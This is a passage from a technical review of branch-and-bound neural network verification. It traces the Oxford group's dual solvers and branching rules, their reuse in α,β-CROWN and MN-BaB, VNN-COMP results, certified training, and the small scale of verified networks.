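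On a network with ordinary training, Active Set produced better average bounds than Gurobi with one extra constraint per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. The group also tested it in full verification, on 100 properties for each network. The program started with bounds that were quick to compute and switched to Active Set when it estimated that the smaller search would make up for the extra computation. Compared with the earlier Proximal solver, this reduced the average time from 884 seconds to 415 on Base, from 568 to 163 on Wide and from 281 to 200 on Deep. On Base, the average number of cases fell from about 82,700 to 10,400.

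Tightening the bounds further didn't always speed up the search. Running Active Set for 600 rounds per bound instead of 100 made the search faster on Base and Deep but slower on Wide. Running it for 1,650 rounds made the search slower on all three.

An earlier version, with Active Set alone, appeared at ICLR in 2021. The extended paper added a second sparse method, Saddle Point, because Active Set needs more memory for every constraint it adds. Saddle Point can use all the constraints, but it stores only running totals of their multipliers and updates at most one constraint per neuron in each round, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the size of the network. To make this work, the group had to cap the multipliers, which can lower the best bound the method reaches. Saddle Point was usually slower than Active Set in full verification, so it is most useful when memory is limited.

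### BaDNB and its shortlist of splits

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, combined the Proximal solver with a new branching heuristic in a system called Branch and Dual Network Bound (BaDNB). The new rule, Filtered Smart Branching, is a compromise between BaBSR's quick score and slow strong branching:

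1. Score every undecided ReLU with two cheap formulas, one adapted from BaBSR's main score and the other from its backup score.
2. Keep the top ReLU in each layer under each formula, which gives at most two candidates per layer.
3. For each candidate, compute quick lower bounds for the two halves of the split.
4. Choose the split whose worse half has the highest bound.

On the Deep network, this means testing at most ten splits out of thousands. The quick bounds come from Wong and Kolter's method and from CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues that passes linear bounds backwards through the network once. De Palma and colleagues showed that the result of such a pass corresponds to one choice of multipliers in their dual, so they could also start Proximal from CROWN's result and improve on it.

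They used the same Proximal bounds for every branching rule they compared. The graph network is Lu and Kumar's learned rule, retrained for this test.

| Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 823 s | 524 s | 234 s |
| Graph network | 634 s | 275 s | 88 s |
| Filtered Smart Branching | 546 s | 247 s | 32 s |

The hand-written rule, which needed no training, beat the learned one on all three networks. This weakens the case for learned branching, at least on these problems.

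BaDNB also saves time by computing the hidden layers' bounds once, at the start, and reusing them, whereas BaBSR updates them after every split. On Base, this raised the average number of cases from about 56,800 to 97,200 but cut the time from 385 seconds to 329. Finally, BaDNB spends more rounds on each bound once further splits start to bring less improvement.

The abstract reports that average verification times were cut "by factors up to 50" but doesn't name the baseline. The factor of 50 is consistent with the comparison with ERAN, another group's verification toolbox, on the Deep network. The table compares BaDNB with the fastest outside system on each network. The last two networks in the table are larger, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs.

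| Network | BaDNB | Fastest outside system | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 309 s | ERAN, 806 s | 2.6 times |
| Wide | 166 s | ERAN, 632 s | 3.8 times |
| Deep | 10.5 s | ERAN, 546 s | 52 times |
| 16,643 ReLUs | 211 s | VeriNet, 846 s | 4.0 times |
| 49,411 ReLUs | 667 s | VeriNet, 1,225 s | 1.8 times |

So a speed-up of two to four times is more typical, and even that comparison isn't equal, because BaDNB ran on a GPU and the outside systems ran on CPUs. On the two larger networks, VeriNet's results came from a competition with a five-minute limit, but the group counted each of its timeouts as a full hour. This inflates VeriNet's average times, since it might have solved some of those properties within the hour. ERAN also left fewer Base properties unsolved than BaDNB, 5% against 7%.

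The tests of separate parts are better evidence because they used the same program and mostly the same hardware. On Deep, dual bounds cut the average time from 783 seconds with Gurobi to 207. Most of the later fall to 10.5 seconds came from the branching rule and the faster treatment of hidden layers. Good multipliers still mattered. BaBSR timed out on 66% of the Base properties when the group used only the one-pass bounds without improving them further, compared with 20% when it used Proximal. BaDNB also didn't include the tighter relaxation from the convex barrier work, which was just as fast on Wide (163 seconds) with BaBSR's old branching score.

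### Functions as multipliers

The duals so far are for networks that always give the same output for the same input. Some networks are random by design, such as Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. A useful property of such a network is a statement about an average or a probability. In *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues extended dual bounds to these properties by replacing the usual linear multipliers with functions.

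In this setting the two copies of a layer's values are whole distributions. A linear multiplier can compare only their averages, so two distributions with the same average look identical even if one is much more spread out. Suppose a layer's output $X$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the property is that the average of $0.5 - X^2$ is at most zero. The true average is −0.5. With a multiplier function $\lambda$, the upper bound is

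$$\max_{-1 \le x \le 1}\big[0.5 - x^2 - \lambda(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(X)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If $\lambda(x) = \theta x$ for some number $\theta$, the second term is zero, and choosing $x = 0$ always makes the first at least 0.5. No linear multiplier can prove the property. With $\lambda(x) = -x^2$, the first term is 0.5 and the second is −1, so the bound is exactly −0.5.

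Berrada and colleagues proved that any choice of functions gives a valid bound, and that for properties about averages, some choice gives the exact answer. That choice is generally too hard to compute with, so they picked a simple family of functions and adjusted its parameters step by step.

For a Bayesian network that reads handwritten digits, they raised the share of images whose classification was proven robust from 60.2% to 74.6%. They also tested whether a network with dropout, which switches off units at random, could tell CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar kinds of images. They measured this by AUC, where 100% is perfect and random guessing scores 50%. The guaranteed minimum AUC under small changes to the unfamiliar images rose from 0% to 29%, which is still too low to prove that the network does better than chance.

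## What later verifiers took from this work

De Palma's claim of influence in *Efficient neural network verification and training* could mean several things. Later researchers may have adopted the group's description of verification as branch and bound, crediting Bunel and colleagues for it. They may have reused a component, such as the BaBSR branching rule, or tested their own tools on benchmark problems that the Oxford group built. A reused component is the strongest evidence because the later tool runs it, whereas a citation may have had no effect on how the tool works.

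### How α,β-CROWN handles splits

The main test of this work's influence is α,β-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, at least five times. It grew out of CROWN, which passes linear bounds backwards through a network. CROWN is fast on a GPU, but it can't use split constraints. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between −1 and 1, and an earlier split requires $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, CROWN still allows every pair of values in that range, including those where $x_1 < x_2$.

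Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by giving each split constraint a multiplier, β. Suppose the backward pass has reduced one case to the linear lower bound $2x_1 - x_2 + 1.5$. Plain CROWN takes $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$ and gets −1.5, although that input breaks the constraint. The new method minimises

$$2x_1 - x_2 + 1.5 - \beta\,(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

The subtracted term is never negative for any input in the case, so the new expression can't exceed the old one there, and its minimum is a valid lower bound. Setting β = 0.5 raises the bound to −0.5, and setting β = 1 raises it to 0.5, which is enough to settle the case.

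In a full network, the verifier adds each β term when the backward pass reaches the layer with the split ReLU. It then uses gradient ascent to improve all the multipliers and the α values together. The α values are the slopes (from 0 to 1) of the lines that bound undecided ReLUs from below.

Wang and colleagues proved that if the hidden layers' bounds stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints. The verifier can also tighten the hidden layers' bounds as it runs, and can then give a tighter final bound than that linear program.

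The multipliers also made the combination of CROWN and branch and bound complete. Some splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all. A linear program can detect this, but plain CROWN can't. Kaidi Xu and colleagues had run into the problem in *Fast and Complete* (2020) and pointed out that earlier work, including Bunel and colleagues', had usually taken completeness for granted. With the β multipliers, the bound of an impossible case can rise without limit, so the verifier can recognise and discard it.

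### Which parts came from Oxford

β works much like the multipliers in the Oxford duals, but it is not an Oxford component. Wang and colleagues derived it from bound propagation, and again from the dual of a linear program. They treat Lagrangian decomposition as a rival method that needs many iterations. CROWN, the α slopes and the GPU library underneath all came from Zhang, Xu and their collaborators.

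Wang and colleagues credit the branch-and-bound framework to Bunel and colleagues, and they run their verifier with two branching rules, BaBSR and Filtered Smart Branching. They also credit De Palma and colleagues, among others, for bounding many cases in one batch.

Their experiments measured how much the newer rule helped, using 100 properties for each of the three OVAL networks and a limit of one hour per property.

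| Branching rule in β-CROWN | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 226 s | 118 s | 6.1 s |
| Filtered Smart Branching | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s |

The comparison is fair because only the branching rule changes between the rows. Filtered Smart Branching nearly halved the time on Base and made little difference on Deep. Wang and colleagues also report large gains over other verifiers, but they copied those verifiers' times from the original reports, so the hardware may differ.

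The OVAL team (De Palma, Jaeckle and Kumar) also borrowed from other researchers. *Beta-CROWN* came out in March 2021, and by June the team had built it into their competition entry, as Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) record in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. The entry used β-CROWN for bounds, Active Set for harder properties and Filtered Smart Branching for splits.

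The α,β-CROWN team has since added parts of its own. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which adds constraints that can link neurons in any layers. A standard integer-programming solver finds these constraints on the CPU while the GPU does the branching. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presented GenBaB for networks with curved functions instead of ReLUs. A curve has no natural point to split it, so the team computed good points in advance and stored them in a table. They also designed a new rule for choosing which neuron to split.

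The tool's developers still cite Bunel and colleagues' 2018 paper for branch and bound in their description for *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). They don't mention BaBSR or Filtered Smart Branching, though the description is short.

### Verifiers from other groups

MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, is the clearest case of reuse outside the CROWN line. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), Ferrari, Müller and colleagues credit branch and bound to Bunel and colleagues. They took their handling of splits from β-CROWN and used their own group's relaxation, which links several neurons at once.

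Neither Oxford branching rule accounts for those links, so Ferrari and colleagues designed one that does. For one residual network (a network with shortcut connections between layers), MN-BaB proved robustness on 45 of 100 images with Filtered Smart Branching, 47 with BaBSR and 51 with the new rule. They also tried dividing each score by the estimated computation the split would require. With that change, the new rule did better than BaBSR on four of their eight networks and worse on the other four, so Oxford's hand-written score was still competitive inside a quite different verifier.

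Other tools took less. NeuralSAT's developers describe it as a satisfiability solver that learns from conflicts, combined with bounds on the network, and they name no OVAL component. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still had the Reluplex procedure at its core in 2021. Its team added bounds from an ETH method and an integer-programming mode, again with nothing from OVAL. (That describes the 2021 entry, not the later Marabou 2.0.)

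Two 2026 papers cite the group's work without reusing it. *E-Globe* lists Filtered Smart Branching and BaBSB as existing branching rules, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* includes three of the group's papers in its reference list. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, uses branch and bound with bounds from α-CROWN and β-CROWN. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) cites the *Beta-CROWN* paper as its reference for branch and bound. The branch-and-bound description has become so standard that some researchers no longer trace it to Bunel and colleagues.

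The group's dual solvers have had less influence on these tools. The oval-group GitHub page has public repositories for the decomposition and convex-barrier code, but no team in the 2026 competition names either one as part of its verifier.

### Results in the competition

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, was a friendly event in which teams ran their own tools. In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves, on cloud machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark got 100 points. α,β-CROWN came first with 779.7, followed by VeriNet with 705.0, ERAN with 643.4 and OVAL with 581.8. When start-up time was subtracted differently, OVAL finished 0.9 points ahead of ERAN, so the organisers gave both third place.

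OVAL lost more points to its narrow coverage than to any lack of speed. It was 198 points behind the winner, and 163 of those came from two benchmarks. One had only residual networks and half of the other used sigmoid units, neither of which OVAL supported.

OVAL did not return to VNN-COMP in 2022. α,β-CROWN won again that year, and in 2023 and 2024. In 2026, 13 tools competed, none from OVAL. α,β-CROWN led the main track with 2,344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). Ladner and colleagues note that, as in 2025, the best tools combined bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

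Vibecheck is a newcomer that nearly won, though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. They list slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN among its methods, and a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new".

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, independently tested whether one verifier is better than the rest, as a competition ranking can suggest. The study used 79 image networks, with 100 properties each, and two of its eight verifiers, BaBSB and BaDNB, came from Kumar's group. König kept every tool's default settings, as an ordinary user might, whereas competitors tune theirs. In the 2025 competition, they chose their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition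 (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of BaDNB, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB settled 2,308 of 2,500 properties, but all three settled only 948 of them. One weak tool could produce such a gap, so König also measured how much each verifier added to what the others could solve. König concluded that the top tools strongly complement each other and that none consistently dominates, so it makes sense to try several when verifying a particular network.

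### The OVAL problems as a common test

For the 2021 competition, the group built a harder set, oval21, with ten images for each of its three CIFAR-10 networks. To limit the size of the pixel change, the group searched for two values instead of relying on BaBSR. The first was the smallest size at which standard bounds stop proving robustness, and the second was the largest at which a common attack still fails. The group set the limit two-thirds of the way from the first to the second, so values of 2/255 and 5/255 would give a limit of 4/255.

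OVAL and α,β-CROWN each settled 14 of these 30 problems in 2021, and VeriNet settled 13. OVAL scored the most points because it was usually the fastest, but its own team had supplied the problems. The competition reused the set a year later. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists times for the first problem of 8.7 seconds for α,β-CROWN, 14.9 for VeriNet and 82 for MN-BaB.

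The set from 2020 is now too easy. Zhang and colleagues solved all of it with GCP-CROWN, averaging under five seconds per problem. But oval21 was still one of four sources for the Relusplitter benchmark in 2026. Each Relusplitter problem is an older problem with its network rewritten so that the output stays the same but more of the ReLUs are undecided, which makes the property harder to prove.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

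De Palma, Bunel, Dvijotham, Kumar and others also worked on how networks are trained. Training against attacks teaches a network to resist only the altered images that an attack finds, so it can underestimate the worst case. Training on interval bounds overestimates the worst case, which tends to lower accuracy. Gowal, Dvijotham, Bunel, Kohli and colleagues had studied the interval method in 2018, without Kumar.

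In their 2024 paper on expressive losses, De Palma and colleagues mixed the two. One of their methods, MTL-IBP, minimises

$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{bounds}},$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the loss on the attacked image is 0.4 and the loss from interval bounds is 2.4, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.6. Raising $w$ makes the network easier to verify, usually at some cost in accuracy on unaltered images.

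The method was still in use in 2026, when Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with it for a VNN-COMP benchmark and described them as state-of-the-art. One of them classifies 83.54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.04% of the images keep the right label when each pixel changes by up to 2/255.

A wider version of that network reached 85.37% ordinary accuracy but only 60.28% proven accuracy. Even with 1,000 seconds per property, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the wider network's properties, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. The wider network may well be more robust, but nobody can currently prove it.

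### Small networks and narrow properties

The main objection to this work is that the networks it verifies are tiny compared with the models now in wide use. Wang and colleagues conceded in 2021 that every branch-and-bound verifier, including theirs, was limited to models "far from the ImageNet scale", the scale of networks that classify full-size photographs. Large language models, with billions of parameters, are much larger still.

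The properties are also narrow. Most concern small changes to the pixels of one image, and even these can be the wrong properties to check. Afzal (2026), in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, found that many counter-examples from leading verifiers are false positives because of how researchers define robustness. In one case, a network that was confident about a picture of a horse misclassified altered versions of it, but only with low confidence. Afzal proposes properties that ignore such errors, and expresses these properties by adding layers to the network.

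Verifiers can now handle larger networks. Christopher Brix and colleagues report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) that both networks and properties grew every year from 2020 to 2022. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400, which is too high for it to have scored zero on any benchmark, so it must have settled at least some of the 18 VGG16 properties. The total doesn't show how many of those results were proofs and how many were counter-examples.

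Parameter counts can also make a verifier seem more capable than it is. Another 2026 benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary, which leaves a much smaller space to search.

A better reply to the objection is that some networks that need proofs are small. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision system, has about 13,000 parameters per network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using the verifier for control systems, where the aim is to prove that a function stays positive throughout a region of states. The safety certificates for controllers in one 2026 benchmark have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and must hold over the entire state space, which is a much broader property than robustness around a single image.

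Marco Casadio and colleagues contributed a benchmark with two small sentence classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical queries. They suggest that verified classifiers like these could screen what reaches a larger language model. But the proofs cover only the small classifier, and nobody has verified the separate language model that first turns each sentence into numbers. A user could still phrase a question in a way that falls outside the region the proof covers.
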